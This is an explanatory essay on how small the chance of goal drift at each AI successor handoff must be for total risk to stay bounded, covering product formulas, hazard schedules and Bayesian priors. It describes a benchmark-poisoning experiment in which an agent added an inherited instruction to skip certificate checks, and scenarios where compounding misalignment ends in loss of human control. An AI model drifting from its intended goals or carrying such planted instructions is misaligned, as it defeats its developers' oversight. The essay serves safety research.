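# How small must the chance of goal drift be at each AI handoff for the total risk to stay bounded?

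## What is an AI handoff, and why would small chances of goal drift add up?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and trains a more capable successor, which then does the same. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). AI safety researchers also ask whether the last system in such a chain would still have the goals that the makers of the first one intended.

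Building a successor means doing the work of an AI company's engineers and researchers: deciding which experiments to run, writing the code, overseeing the training and judging the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on June 4, 2026, reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, while people still chose the goals. In November METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help. METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to this, and Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence behind it.

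### Handoffs and goal drift

A handoff is the step at which a successor replaces the AI system that helped to build it. Each system in the chain is a generation, so N handoffs link N+1 generations. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include a model that writes most of the training code for the next model, even if people make all the important decisions. By this definition, handoffs have already begun. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark on the extreme case, in which each version of Claude builds the next one with no human involvement.

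Goal drift happens when a successor's goals differ enough from the intended ones to matter. Real goals presumably shift by degrees, but the arithmetic is much simpler if drift is a yes-or-no event, so a successor counts as drifted once its goals move past a chosen threshold.

A system with the intended goals probably wouldn't want to build one without them, but it could do so by mistake. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) compares the situation to offering Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He refuses it because taking it would lead to killings, which he does not want. The paper argues that an AI should protect most goals in the same way, provided that it can correctly predict the results of its own modifications. The risk is that it predicts wrongly, because nobody writes a present-day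 model's goals into it directly. They come out of training, so a builder can intend to pass on its goals and still fail.

A mistake at one step can also outlive the conditions that produced it. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent, which does the tasks, and its own procedure for making improvements. The experimenters poisoned the benchmark that guided the rewriting with tasks that used self-signed security certificates. The first agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks from outside the benchmark, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean one. This was a bad habit in a small system,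 some way short of a change of goals in a frontier model. Still, it is a reason to keep track of the first drift in a chain: the generations after it start from something already spoiled. (They might also find the flaw and fix it, which the basic calculation ignores.)

### Multiplying the chances

Let the drift probability p_n be the chance of goal drift at handoff n, given no earlier drift. Let the survival probability S_N be the chance that no drift has happened in the first N handoffs. The total risk is then 1 − S_N.

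For a chain to get through N handoffs intact, it has to get through the first N−1 intact and then get through one more. The chance of both is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first:

S_N = S_(N−1) × (1 − p_N)

The same step applies to S_(N−1), then to S_(N−2), and so on back to the start of the chain, where no handoff has happened yet and survival is certain. Multiplying everything out gives

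S_N = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N)

The formula is an identity that holds for any chain of handoffs, because each p_n is already conditional on everything having gone well so far. It therefore doesn't require the handoffs to be independent, which they wouldn't be in practice, since the same lab, methods and blind spots would run through all of them.

A made-up case with heavy dependence illustrates this. Suppose a lab's training method is equally likely to be sound, in which case drift never happens, or flawed, in which case drift has a 40% chance at every handoff. Then p_1 is 20%. If the first handoff goes well, the chance that the method is flawed falls from 50% to 37.5%, so p_2 is 15%. The chance of getting through both handoffs without drift is 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%. Averaging the two possibilities gives the same answer, since a sound method always survives two handoffs and a flawed one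 survives them 36% of the time. Using 20% for both handoffs would wrongly give 64%. Multiplying the probabilities assumes independence only if the later ones ignore what the earlier successes revealed.

The condition also means that p_n is the chance that a builder which still has the intended goals produces a successor which does not. So p_n does not depend on how a builder that had already drifted would behave, or on whether it would try to pass on its own goals.

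Now take three handoffs with drift probabilities of 2%, 1% and 3%. Survival is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97, which comes to 94.1%.

| Handoff | Drift probability | Chance that the first drift happens here | Survival probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.98% | 97.02% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.91% | 94.11% |

The third column gives a second route to the total risk. A chain can have its first drift at only one handoff, so the chances in that column add up to the chance of any drift at all, 5.89%. And each entry is the drift probability at that handoff multiplied by the chance of having arrived there intact, which can never be more than 1. In symbols:

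1 − S_N = p_1 + S_1 p_2 + … + S_(N−1) p_N ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N

So the total risk is never above the plain sum of the drift probabilities, here 6%.

The total risk is close to the sum of the drift probabilities, s, when that sum is small. Every survival probability along the way is at least as large as the final one, S_N, so the total risk is at least S_N times s. Since the total risk is also 1 − S_N, it lies between s/(1+s) and s. For s = 6%, that range is 5.66% to 6%. For s = 1%, it is 0.99% to 1%, and for most purposes one can simply add the probabilities. The approximation gets worse as the sum grows. Two handoffs with a 50% chance of drift each have a sum of 100%, but the total risk is 75%.

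This bound means that a developer can keep the total risk to 5% or less by keeping the sum of the drift probabilities to 5% or less, however they are spread over the chain. For example, every handoff could carry an equal risk, or the first could carry a large risk and the later ones tiny risks.

A drift probability is uninformative unless we know the size of the step it applies to. Some people count whole models as generations, and others count single changes to a program. The formula works for either, and counting smaller steps does not by itself create any risk. For example, a handoff between two models with a 2% chance of drift could also be counted as twenty successive changes with a chance of about 0.1% each.

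### Where the argument comes from

In an early published version of this worry, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that an AI modifying itself might need to make a million consecutive code changes without any of them having catastrophic effects. They gave no probabilities, but they were fairly hopeful. Code runs on a chip that is almost perfectly deterministic, and they thought this might allow strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, including how it rewrites itself, even where nobody could guarantee the outcome of its actions.

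Eliezer Yudkowsky, the paper's lead author, spelled out the probability argument in a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong in the early 2010s, by then using a figure of a billion modifications. He argued that if each modification carried a conditionally independent chance of warping the goal system, the chance of failure over the whole series would be nearly 1. "Conditionally independent" here means roughly that each step brings a fresh chance of failure even if all the earlier steps went well. He was arguing against designers who would settle for a safety plan they believed had a 40% chance of working. He thought they would never look at the problem closely enough to notice that their real chance of failure was close to 100%, not 60%.

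As stated, the argument doesn't specify how small the chance at each step is, and its conclusion depends on that. It needs a reason to think that nobody could get the chance far below one in a billion. Yudkowsky doubted that statistical methods could deliver such tiny probabilities, since the assumptions behind them would have to be true, and he looked to mathematical proof instead. *Tiling agents*, a reference entry that lists a June 6, 2013 post of his on the subject, explains that an agent could trust the agents it generates, and those that they generate in turn, if it could formally prove that their conclusions will be true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle to the most direct version of this approach.

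One reply to Yudkowsky's comment suggested another way the plan might work. The chance of drift at each iteration could quickly go to zero, for instance if a system that was growing more powerful used some of its new computing power to make each modification more secure than the last. The writer worried that a system might instead save resources by accepting a fixed chance of one in ten billion each time, and considered this fatal. But over a billion modifications, those chances add up to one in ten, so the total risk is at most 10%, and the fixed chance would be fatal only in a far longer chain.

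"Quickly" still needs a precise meaning. *You must on average be improving to not guarantee failure*, a LessWrong post about endless series of risky steps in general, points out that failure is certain unless the chance of success at each step approaches 1, and that failure is still certain if the chance approaches 1 too slowly.

The worry has since spread from forum threads to the publications of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Anthropic describes three possible futures, and in the third, AI systems become capable of full recursive self-improvement. The company says it is least certain about how, or whether, the alignment problem gets solved in that future. The rare misalignment found in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control of the models. Anthropic also describes a hopeful alternative, in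 which the models are aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find and apply solutions that people have not reached. They might also be wise enough to halt development if they could not find any.

In the notation above, the bad case is one where the drift probability rises from one handoff to the next, which is worse than the small, constant risk per handoff that Yudkowsky had in mind. If the models solve the problem, the probability falls. If they halt, the chain ends, and a short chain can have a low total risk even when its individual handoffs are not especially safe.

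The product formula does not fit Anthropic's description perfectly, because Anthropic describes a compounding rate of misbehavior that is already above zero, whereas the formula treats drift as an event that either has or has not happened. One can reconcile the two by saying that drift occurs at the handoff where the rate first gets high enough to matter, but somebody has to choose that level, and the drift probabilities will depend on the choice.

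Anthropic gives no figures for any of this, although Clark has elsewhere illustrated the compounding with an alignment technique that works 99.9% of the time. The company also says that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell which of the two trends they are on.

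## What happens if the chance of drift is the same at every handoff?

The simplest assumption is that every handoff carries the same drift probability, p. All the factors in the product are then equal, and the survival probability becomes a power:

S_N = (1 − p)^N

With p = 10%, survival is 90% after one handoff, 81% after two and 72.9% after three. Each handoff removes a tenth of the remaining survival probability, so the losses get smaller but never stop.

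A constant chance of drift is a stronger assumption than it looks. Since p_n is the chance of drift given that everything has gone well so far, it stays constant only if a run of successes is no evidence about the next handoff. A chain that has come through 400 handoffs intact must be as likely to drift at its next handoff as a new chain is at its first. Statisticians call such processes memoryless, and the decay of a radioactive atom is an example.

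### Half-life and mean wait

For small p, an exponential is a good approximation to the power. The logarithm of S_N is N ln(1 − p), and ln(1 − p) equals −p − p²/2 − p³/3 and so on. If p is small, the first term dominates, which gives

S_N ≈ exp(−pN)

The approximation is always too high, because the terms it leaves out are all negative. For 500 handoffs at 1% each, it gives 0.67%, and the exact answer is 0.66%. It is inaccurate when p is large. For two handoffs at 50% each, it gives 37% instead of 25%.

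The half-life is the number of handoffs it takes for the survival probability to fall to one half. Setting exp(−pN) equal to 1/2 gives N = ln 2 / p, or about 0.693/p. At a 1% chance of drift per handoff, the half-life is about 69 handoffs.

If the chance of drift at each handoff is p, the mean number of handoffs until drift, counting the one where it happens, is 1/p. If W is this mean, the first handoff contributes 1 to it. With probability 1 − p, no drift occurs at that handoff, and because the process is memoryless, the mean number of further handoffs is again W. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. At 1% per handoff, the mean is 100 handoffs.

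The mean wait is longer than the half-life because a few chains last a very long time and pull up the average. A developer who hears that drift takes 1,000 handoffs on average might feel safe planning a chain of that length, but the chance of completing it without drift is only about 37%.

| Drift probability per handoff | Half-life (handoffs) | S_N, N = 10 | S_N, N = 50 | S_N, N = 500 | S_N, N = 1,000,000 |
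|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 90.44% | 60.50% | 0.66% | about 2 × 10^−4365 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 99.00% | 95.12% | 60.64% | about 3 × 10^−435 |
| 0.0001% | 693,147 | 99.999% | 99.995% | 99.95% | 36.79% |

For small p, the probability of survival depends almost entirely on the product pN. Fifty handoffs at 1% and 500 handoffs at 0.1% both have a product of 0.5, and their survival probabilities differ by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. When the product is well below 1, the total risk is roughly equal to it. When the product is well above 1, survival is very unlikely. A drift probability of one in a million is therefore excellent for 500 handoffs but bad for a million, so judging whether it is low enough requires an estimate of how many handoffs to expect.

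### Jack Clark's example

The middle row of the table is close to an example in Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Import AI. Clark warns of "compounding error" when AI systems build their successors. He writes that an alignment technique that starts out 99.9% accurate becomes 95.12% accurate after 50 generations and 60.5% accurate after 500.

The first figure is right, since 0.999 to the power of 50 is 95.12%. The second should be 60.6%, because 0.999 to the power of 500 is 60.64%. Clark's 60.5% is what a technique with 99% accuracy would give after 50 generations, so he may have picked up the result of a neighboring calculation. The slip makes no difference to his argument, and it vanishes in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, which rounds the two figures to 95% and 60%. (Strictly, 500 generations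 have only 499 handoffs between them, but Clark evidently counts one use of the technique per generation.)

A bigger problem is what "accurate" means. The formula applies only if 99.9% is the chance that a builder with the intended goals produces a successor that also has them. People more often measure alignment as a share of behavior, such as the share of test conversations in which a model acts as its developer wants, which is not the chance that goals survive. A model that behaves well in 999 conversations out of 1,000 might have the intended goals and occasionally blunder, in which case no drift has happened. Or it might have different goals that rarely change its behavior in conversations of this kind, in which case drift has already happened.

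The share of behavior that is right can also compound, but only under extra assumptions. If developers train every model afresh and the technique gets 99.9% of each model's behavior right, the 500th model is as good as the first. Clark's curve requires each model to inherit all the faults of the one before and add new ones in 0.1% of the behavior that was still right. The result after 500 generations is again 60.6%, but it now means that every such chain ends in a model with faults in 39% of its behavior, not that 39% of chains have drifted.

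Even a modest amount of repair can limit this risk. If each model corrects a tenth of the faults it inherits but still adds new ones at the same rate, the faulty share levels off at just under 1%, however long the chain gets.

*SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for safeguards on recursive self-improvement, has a better-specified version of the calculation. It defines the event in each cycle as a rise in a quality score, and assumes that changes in the score are independent and follow the same bell curve. If the chance of a rise is 60% per cycle, the chance of ten rises in a row is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. The formula fits because the score either rises in a given cycle or doesn't. But a single fall in the score is not a catastrophe, and a system that improves in six cycles out of ten could easily finish well ahead of where it started. The chance of an unbroken run matters only if one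 break is enough to spoil everything, and the worry about goal drift is that one break might be enough.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) does treat alignment as a yes-or-no matter. He considers a plan in which people start the process, put an AI in charge of alignment research and then give no further input. He argues that the combined system they start with is either successfully aligned with humanity or it isn't, with a possible exception if the system could faithfully simulate human beings and so keep consulting them. This supports the yes-or-no half of Clark's example, but it also suggests that much of the outcome is settled at the start, whereas Clark's calculation has a fresh 0.1% chance of failure in every generation.

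Clark concludes that things can go wrong quickly unless an alignment approach is "100% accurate" and has a theoretical basis for staying accurate as systems get smarter. The first condition is too strict for a chain of limited length. If the chance of drift is one in a million per handoff, the total risk over 500 handoffs is 0.05%, far below the 39% in his example.

His second condition matters more, but his figures leave it out. Clark worries mainly that today's techniques may break once AI systems are much smarter than their supervisors, yet his example keeps the failure rate at 0.1% throughout. If the rate instead started at 0.1% and were multiplied by 1.01 at every handoff, it would reach 14% by the 500th, and the chance of getting through all 500 would be about one in three million. The 60.6% is therefore optimistic if Clark's worry is correct.

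### Evidence from long tasks

Nobody has observed enough AI handoffs to know whether the chance of drift is the same at each one. Researchers have studied a similar question within single long tasks, where failures are common enough to count. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human one day would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

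Ord tested this on METR's data from 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. If the failure rate is constant, the longest tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) later compared three shapes of decline across 36 combinations of model and task. In 28 of them, the best fit was a geometric curve, which is what a constant chance of failure per step produces. In most of the others, results stayed near-perfect up to some critical length and then dropped sharply.

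By then Ord had changed his mind, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the failure rate probably declines during a task. His reason was Hamilton's (2026) analysis, which fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve. The curve has a parameter k, which is below 1 if the failure rate falls during a task, equal to 1 if it stays constant and above 1 if it rises. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6 and were significantly below 1 for every model.

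That conclusion is now in doubt as well. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same declining curve. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so the attempts that last are mostly on easy tasks, and the average rate falls even though each task's rate stays constant. In a simulation where every task had a constant rate, the standard fit gave k = 0.53, which looks like a clear decline. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish a real decline from this mixing effect. When Zhao reanalyzed METR's repeated runs, no model showed a clear decline within tasks, and under some assumptions several frontier models showed signs of a rising rate.

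None of this measures goal drift, because an agent that fails a coding task usually still has its original goals. But Zhao's point about mixtures also applies to handoffs. If someone pooled the records of many labs' chains, the chains from labs with bad methods would tend to drop out first, and the surviving chains would seem to get safer with every handoff even if no lab had improved.

The same thing happens with a single chain when nobody knows how good its method is. In the earlier made-up case of a lab whose method was either sound or flawed, both possible rates are constant, yet p_n falls from 20% at the first handoff to 0.24% at the eleventh. Survival levels off at 50%, the chance that the method was sound, and nearly all the risk is in the first few handoffs. So a constant p_n describes a chain whose risk is already known, or one where each handoff brings a new danger that past successes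 give no evidence about, but not one whose handoffs may share a flaw.

### A floor under the chance of drift

The drift probability doesn't have to be constant for survival to tend to zero. It is enough that it never falls below some fixed positive number, ε. This is the floor result, and the proof is short. If every p_n is at least ε, then every factor 1 − p_n is at most 1 − ε, and therefore

S_N ≤ (1 − ε)^N

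The right-hand side is the survival probability of a chain with a constant drift probability of ε. It halves after a fixed number of handoffs, so it approaches zero as the chain grows, and so does S_N. In an endless chain, drift therefore happens with probability 1. This holds even if the drift probability varies and the handoffs aren't independent, as long as the chance of drift is still at least ε after any run of successes. The lab with the unknown method doesn't meet this condition, which is why its survival probability could level off at 50%.

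If only every thousandth handoff has a drift probability of at least ε, the chance of survival still tends to zero, but a thousand times more slowly. The same is true whenever infinitely many handoffs have a drift probability of at least ε, however far apart they are. An endless chain can therefore have a positive chance of survival only if its drift probabilities tend to zero.

There is some reason to expect a floor on the chance of drift at each handoff. Hamilton objects to METR's method of fitting success rates because it forces the failure rate on very short tasks toward zero, whereas even the best systems keep making some random errors. Handoffs would have a floor too if building a successor also involves a small amount of error that no improvement removes, and if such errors can sometimes change goals, but both conditions are guesses.

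The result applies to endless chains, and a low enough floor hardly matters in a short one. Over 500 handoffs, a floor of one in a billion adds at most one in two million to the total risk. It would take about 10 million handoffs for that floor alone to produce a total risk of 1%, and about 693 million, or 1.9 million years at one handoff a day, for it to reduce the chance of survival to one half.

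The floor matters again if a handoff means a single change to a program, as it did for Yudkowsky when he wrote about a billion modifications. If the chance of drift at each change is at least one in a billion, the total risk over a billion changes is at least 63%.

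## What happens if the chance of drift falls, but only slowly?

An endless chain of handoffs can avoid drift forever only if the chance of drift at each handoff tends to zero. Even if that chance falls at every handoff and tends to zero, drift can still happen eventually with probability 1. The standard example is the harmonic schedule, where the chance of drift at the nth handoff is proportional to 1/n.

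### The arithmetic of harmonic decline

The easiest version to calculate is p_n = 1/(n+1), so that the chance of drift is 1/2 at the first handoff, 1/3 at the second and 1/4 at the third. The chance of getting through handoff n is then n/(n+1), and

S_N = 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N+1) = 1/(N+1)

because each denominator except the last cancels the numerator that follows it. Survival is 10% after 9 handoffs and 1% after 99. It tends to zero, although the 99th handoff by itself carries only a 1% chance of drift.

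A 50% chance of drift at the first handoff is very high, so let the chance at handoff n be p_n = c/n, where c is the chance at the first handoff and is below 1. With c = 1%, the chance is 0.5% at the second handoff and 0.01% at the hundredth. The sum of the first N chances is c times the harmonic sum, H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

The N terms from 1/(N+1) to 1/(2N) are each at least 1/(2N) and less than 1/N, so together they add between 1/2 and 1 to H_N. Doubling the number of terms therefore always adds at least a half, so the sum eventually passes any limit, as Nicole Oresme proved in around 1350. But because each doubling adds a roughly fixed amount, the sum grows only logarithmically. For large N, H_N is very close to ln N + 0.577. A thousand terms add up to about 7.5, and a billion terms to about 21.3.

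When c is small, S_N is roughly exp(−c H_N), by the same approximation as for a constant chance. Since exp(−c ln N) is N^(−c), this gives

S_N ≈ N^(−c)

up to a constant factor, which is 0.994 for c = 1%. Each time the chain gets ten times longer, survival falls by the same proportion, about 2.3% if c = 1%. Going from a hundred million handoffs to a billion costs no more, proportionally, than going from a hundred to a thousand.

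| Chance of drift at first handoff, c | S_N, N = 10 | S_N, N = 1,000 | S_N, N = 1 million | S_N, N = 1 billion | Handoffs until survival reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.71% | 99.25% | 98.57% | 97.89% | about 6 × 10^300 |
| 1% | 97.11% | 92.78% | 86.59% | 80.81% | about 7 × 10^29 |
| 10% | 74.00% | 46.90% | 23.51% | 11.78% | 527 |
| 50% | 17.62% | 1.78% | 0.06% | 0.002% | 1 |

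### Endless chains and real ones

A chain with c = 1% fails the endless test because its survival probability tends to zero, but that probability would take about 7 × 10^29 handoffs to fall to one half. At a trillion handoffs per second, that is 22 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. With a constant 1% chance of drift at each handoff, survival falls to one half after 69 handoffs. A developer might still find a total risk of 7% over 1,000 handoffs too high, but that objection doesn't depend on what happens at infinity.

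The endless test can also give opposite results for two schedules that nobody could tell apart in practice. Suppose the chance of drift at handoff n is 1% divided by n^1.01 instead of 1% divided by n (the harmonic schedule). The drift probabilities then have a finite sum, which is how *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) defines bounded risk, and the chance of survival never falls below about 37%. After a billion handoffs, though, it is 82.4% on this schedule and 80.8% on the harmonic one.

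The same boundary appears in work on the survival of civilization. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an example in which the level of technology grows as (1+t)^k, where t is time, and safety measures multiply the danger by (1+t)^(−2). The chance of catastrophe per unit of time is then (1+t)^(k−2), and civilization has a positive chance of lasting forever only if k is below 1. At k = 1, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time is 1/(1+t), a continuous version of the harmonic schedule, and the chance of surviving to time t is also 1/(1+t). Handoffs could be similar if more capable successors are harder to align but alignment methods also improve. The long-run risk would then depend on how fast the danger falls after allowing for both.

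If the chance of drift falls too slowly to keep the total risk bounded, the speed of the decline still greatly affects how soon drift becomes likely. In the curve that Hamilton fitted to AI agents' long tasks, the failure rate falls with time t as t^(k−1), and k is about 0.6, which gives t^(−0.4). If the chance of drift started at 1% and fell at that rate from one handoff to the next, the chance of having avoided drift would fall to one half after about 510 handoffs. With k at about 0.37, the value for humans in the same data, this would take about 7,000 handoffs. Handoffs may not follow either curve, and the curves may not be right even for tasks.

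### Laplace's rule of succession

The harmonic schedule arises naturally when somebody estimates the chance of drift from a clean record alone. In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. Under his rule of succession, after n successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial fails is 1/(n+2). Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace the analysis behind the rule to a work of 1774.

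To apply the rule to handoffs, suppose that every handoff has the same chance of drift, q, but that nobody knows what q is. Laplace's assumption is a uniform prior, which means that before seeing any evidence, one treats all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If q were known, the chance of N clean handoffs in a row would be (1−q)^N. Averaging this over all the possible values of q gives

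S_N = ∫₀¹ (1−q)^N dq = 1/(N+1)

After n clean handoffs, the chance that the next one is also clean is S_(n+1)/S_n = (n+1)/(n+2), so the chance of drift is 1/(n+2). Handoff n comes after n−1 clean ones, so p_n = 1/(n+1), the same schedule as in the cancellation above. A developer with 98 clean handoffs and no other information should estimate a 1% chance of drift at the next one.

The rule gives much lower chances for long runs. Dividing S_(n+m) by S_n gives the chance of m more clean handoffs, which is (n+1)/(n+m+1). The chance of doubling the length of any clean record is therefore only slightly better than even. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote an 1847 example from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, in which 100 cases have all gone one way and 1,000 remain. The odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest going the same way. For a chain of AI systems with 100 clean handoffs, that is a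 9.2% chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean.

Ord (2023) adds in *The Lindy Effect* that a run of this kind has a median of about n more successes but an infinite mean. The mean number of clean handoffs in a new chain is the sum of its survival probabilities, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, the harmonic sum again without its first term. Drift is certain eventually, but the average wait is infinite because a few chains with a tiny q last extremely long.

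### Falling estimates and falling hazards

In Laplace's derivation, the real chance of drift, or hazard, stays the same and only the estimate of it falls, as with the lab whose method was unknown. In Ord's words, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." If a lab's real chance of drift is 1% per handoff, it has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 300 handoffs without drift. If it does, Laplace's rule would estimate its chance of drift at 0.33% per handoff, a third of the true figure.

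The distinction matters most when a lab adopts a new training method or its models gain new capabilities. A clean record is evidence about the methods that produced it, so after such a change, past successes may be weak evidence about the next handoff, and the estimated hazard should go back up. But if the lab has actually lowered the hazard, it can study what lowered it and perhaps carry that over to the new method.

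The estimated hazard can fall while the true hazard rises. Ord considers a hazard that grows as a power of time, multiplied by an unknown constant with a uniform prior. If the hazard grows in proportion to time t, the estimate eventually falls as 2/t, because each further period of survival is such strong evidence against large values of the constant. A lab in this position could honestly report that its estimated risk was lower than ever, although each new successor was more dangerous to build than the last. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does when the chance of drift is multiplied by 1.01 at every handoff.

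A floor on q also breaks the harmonic pattern. Suppose we are certain that q is at least 0.1%, and every value from there to 1 is equally likely. After 10,000 clean handoffs, the estimate of q is 0.11%, compared with 0.01% under Laplace's rule. The estimate barely falls after that, so the chance of survival decays exponentially again.

All of this assumes that the developer would have noticed any drift. If some drifts go unnoticed, an apparently clean record is weaker evidence than the formula implies. The developer could test more directly whether the hazard itself has fallen by having one builder train many successors, having a later builder do the same, and comparing how often drift occurs. However, measuring a small chance of drift would take a great many runs.

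### How the prior changes the exponent

Laplace's rule puts the chance of drift at the first handoff at 50%, which is an obvious weakness. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the rule therefore typically overestimates the chance of events that have never happened before. The estimate also depends on what counts as a handoff. The first model generation has a 50% chance of drift if it counts as one handoff, but a 99.9% chance if it counts as 1,000 separate changes, each its own trial. The gap shrinks as evidence comes in, and after 20 generations without drift, the two ways of counting give 4.5% and 4.8% for the next generation. But a lab with only a few handoffs behind it can get very different answers from the same history.

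The usual remedy is a wider family of priors, the beta distributions. Their density is proportional to q^(a−1) × (1−q)^(b−1), where a and b are positive numbers that the user picks. The mean is a/(a+b), and n clean handoffs simply add n to b, so the estimate for the next handoff becomes

p_(n+1) = a/(a+b+n)

Setting a = b = 1 gives Laplace's rule. For large n the estimate is close to a/n whatever b is, so the chance of surviving N handoffs falls as N^(−a). The exponent is a because only chains with q below roughly 1/N are likely to survive that long, and the prior gives such values of q a probability proportional to N^(−a). Long-run survival therefore depends on how much weight the prior puts on values of q very close to zero.

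Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* uses this family to forecast when developers will build human-level AI. It specifies a prior by the probability of the event on the first trial, here a/(a+b), and by a number of "virtual successes", here a. (A "success" in that forecast is building human-level AI, which corresponds to goal drift at a handoff here.) Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the number of virtual successes determines how quickly the estimate changes.

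Two priors can therefore give the same chance of drift at the first handoff but very different chances of surviving a long chain. With a = 1 and b = 99, the chance of drift at the first handoff is 1%, and survival is 99/(N+99), or 9% after 1,000 handoffs. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.99, the first-handoff chance is also 1%, but the estimates follow the schedule p_n = 1%/n exactly, and survival is 93% after 1,000 handoffs. However, this second prior gives a chance of about one half that q is below 10^(−30). Few people would have such confidence in a training method before trying it, so the reassuring figures for c = 1% are hard to justify from a clean record alone, though they are more plausible if the hazard really is falling.

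With a different kind of prior, the chance of drift no longer follows the harmonic pattern. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) points out that under a continuous prior, a law without exceptions has zero probability, however many successes are observed. In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving such a law a positive prior probability. With a 50% chance that drift is impossible, and a uniform prior on q otherwise, n clean handoffs raise the chance that drift is impossible to (n+1)/(n+2). The next handoff then has a drift probability of 1/(n+2)², which falls much faster than 1/(n+2). The chance of survival levels off at 50%, as it did for the lab whose method was either sound or flawed.

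| Prior | Estimated chance of drift at first handoff | Estimate after 100 clean handoffs | Chance that the next 1,000 are also clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 0.98% | 9.2% |
| Beta with a = 1, b = 99 | 1% | 0.50% | 16.6% |
| Beta with a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 50% | 0.50% | 30.2% |
| Beta with a = 0.01, b = 0.99 | 1% | 0.0099% | 97.6% |
| Haldane's, with a 50% chance that drift is impossible | 25% | 0.0096% | 99.1% |

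Depending on the prior, the same 100 clean handoffs can support anything from 9% to 99% confidence that the next 1,000 will be clean. A developer who wants to use Haldane's prior needs a reason to think that drift may be impossible, or at least so unlikely that no real chain would be long enough to show it. A mathematical proof that successors keep their goals might be such a reason. It is harder to see what would justify a 50% chance that drift is effectively impossible for models whose goals come from training.

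## Does the chance of drift have to shrink geometrically?

The harmonic schedule fails over an endless chain because its drift probabilities have an infinite sum. The usual example of a decline that is fast enough is a geometric schedule, in which every handoff carries a fixed fraction, r, of the previous handoff's chance of drift:

p_n = p × r^(n−1)

In *The Precipice*, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security*, Ord applied a schedule like this to the risk of existential catastrophe. He supposed that the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is then 90.4598%.

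### The arithmetic of geometric decline

Let s be the sum of all the drift probabilities, p + pr + pr² + … Multiplying s by r gives the same sum without its first term, so rs = s − p, and therefore

s = p/(1 − r)

In Ord's example, s is 1% divided by 0.1, or 10%. The total risk is never more than the sum of the drift probabilities, so the chance of survival is at least 1 − s. There is also an upper bound. The exponential approximation for a constant chance was always too high because 1 − x is never more than exp(−x). Applying this to each factor of the survival probability and multiplying gives exp(−s). If S_∞ is the chance of surviving the whole endless chain, then

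1 − p/(1−r) ≤ S_∞ ≤ exp(−p/(1−r))

| First chance, p | Ratio, r | Sum, s | Lower bound | S_∞ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2% | 98% | 98.01% | 98.02% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 90.46% | 90.48% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 100% | 0% | 36.70% | 36.79% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 28.88% | 36.79% |

The two bounds are close together when the sum is small. Once the sum reaches 1, the lower bound is no longer useful, although the chance of survival is still positive. With p = 1% and r = 0.99, the chance of drift starts fairly low and falls at every handoff, but the total risk is still 63%.

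The last two schedules have the same sum but different chances of survival, because a few large chances of drift reduce survival more than many small ones with the same sum. If a single handoff carries the whole sum s, the chance of survival is 1 − s. As the same sum is spread over more and more handoffs, the chance of survival approaches exp(−s).

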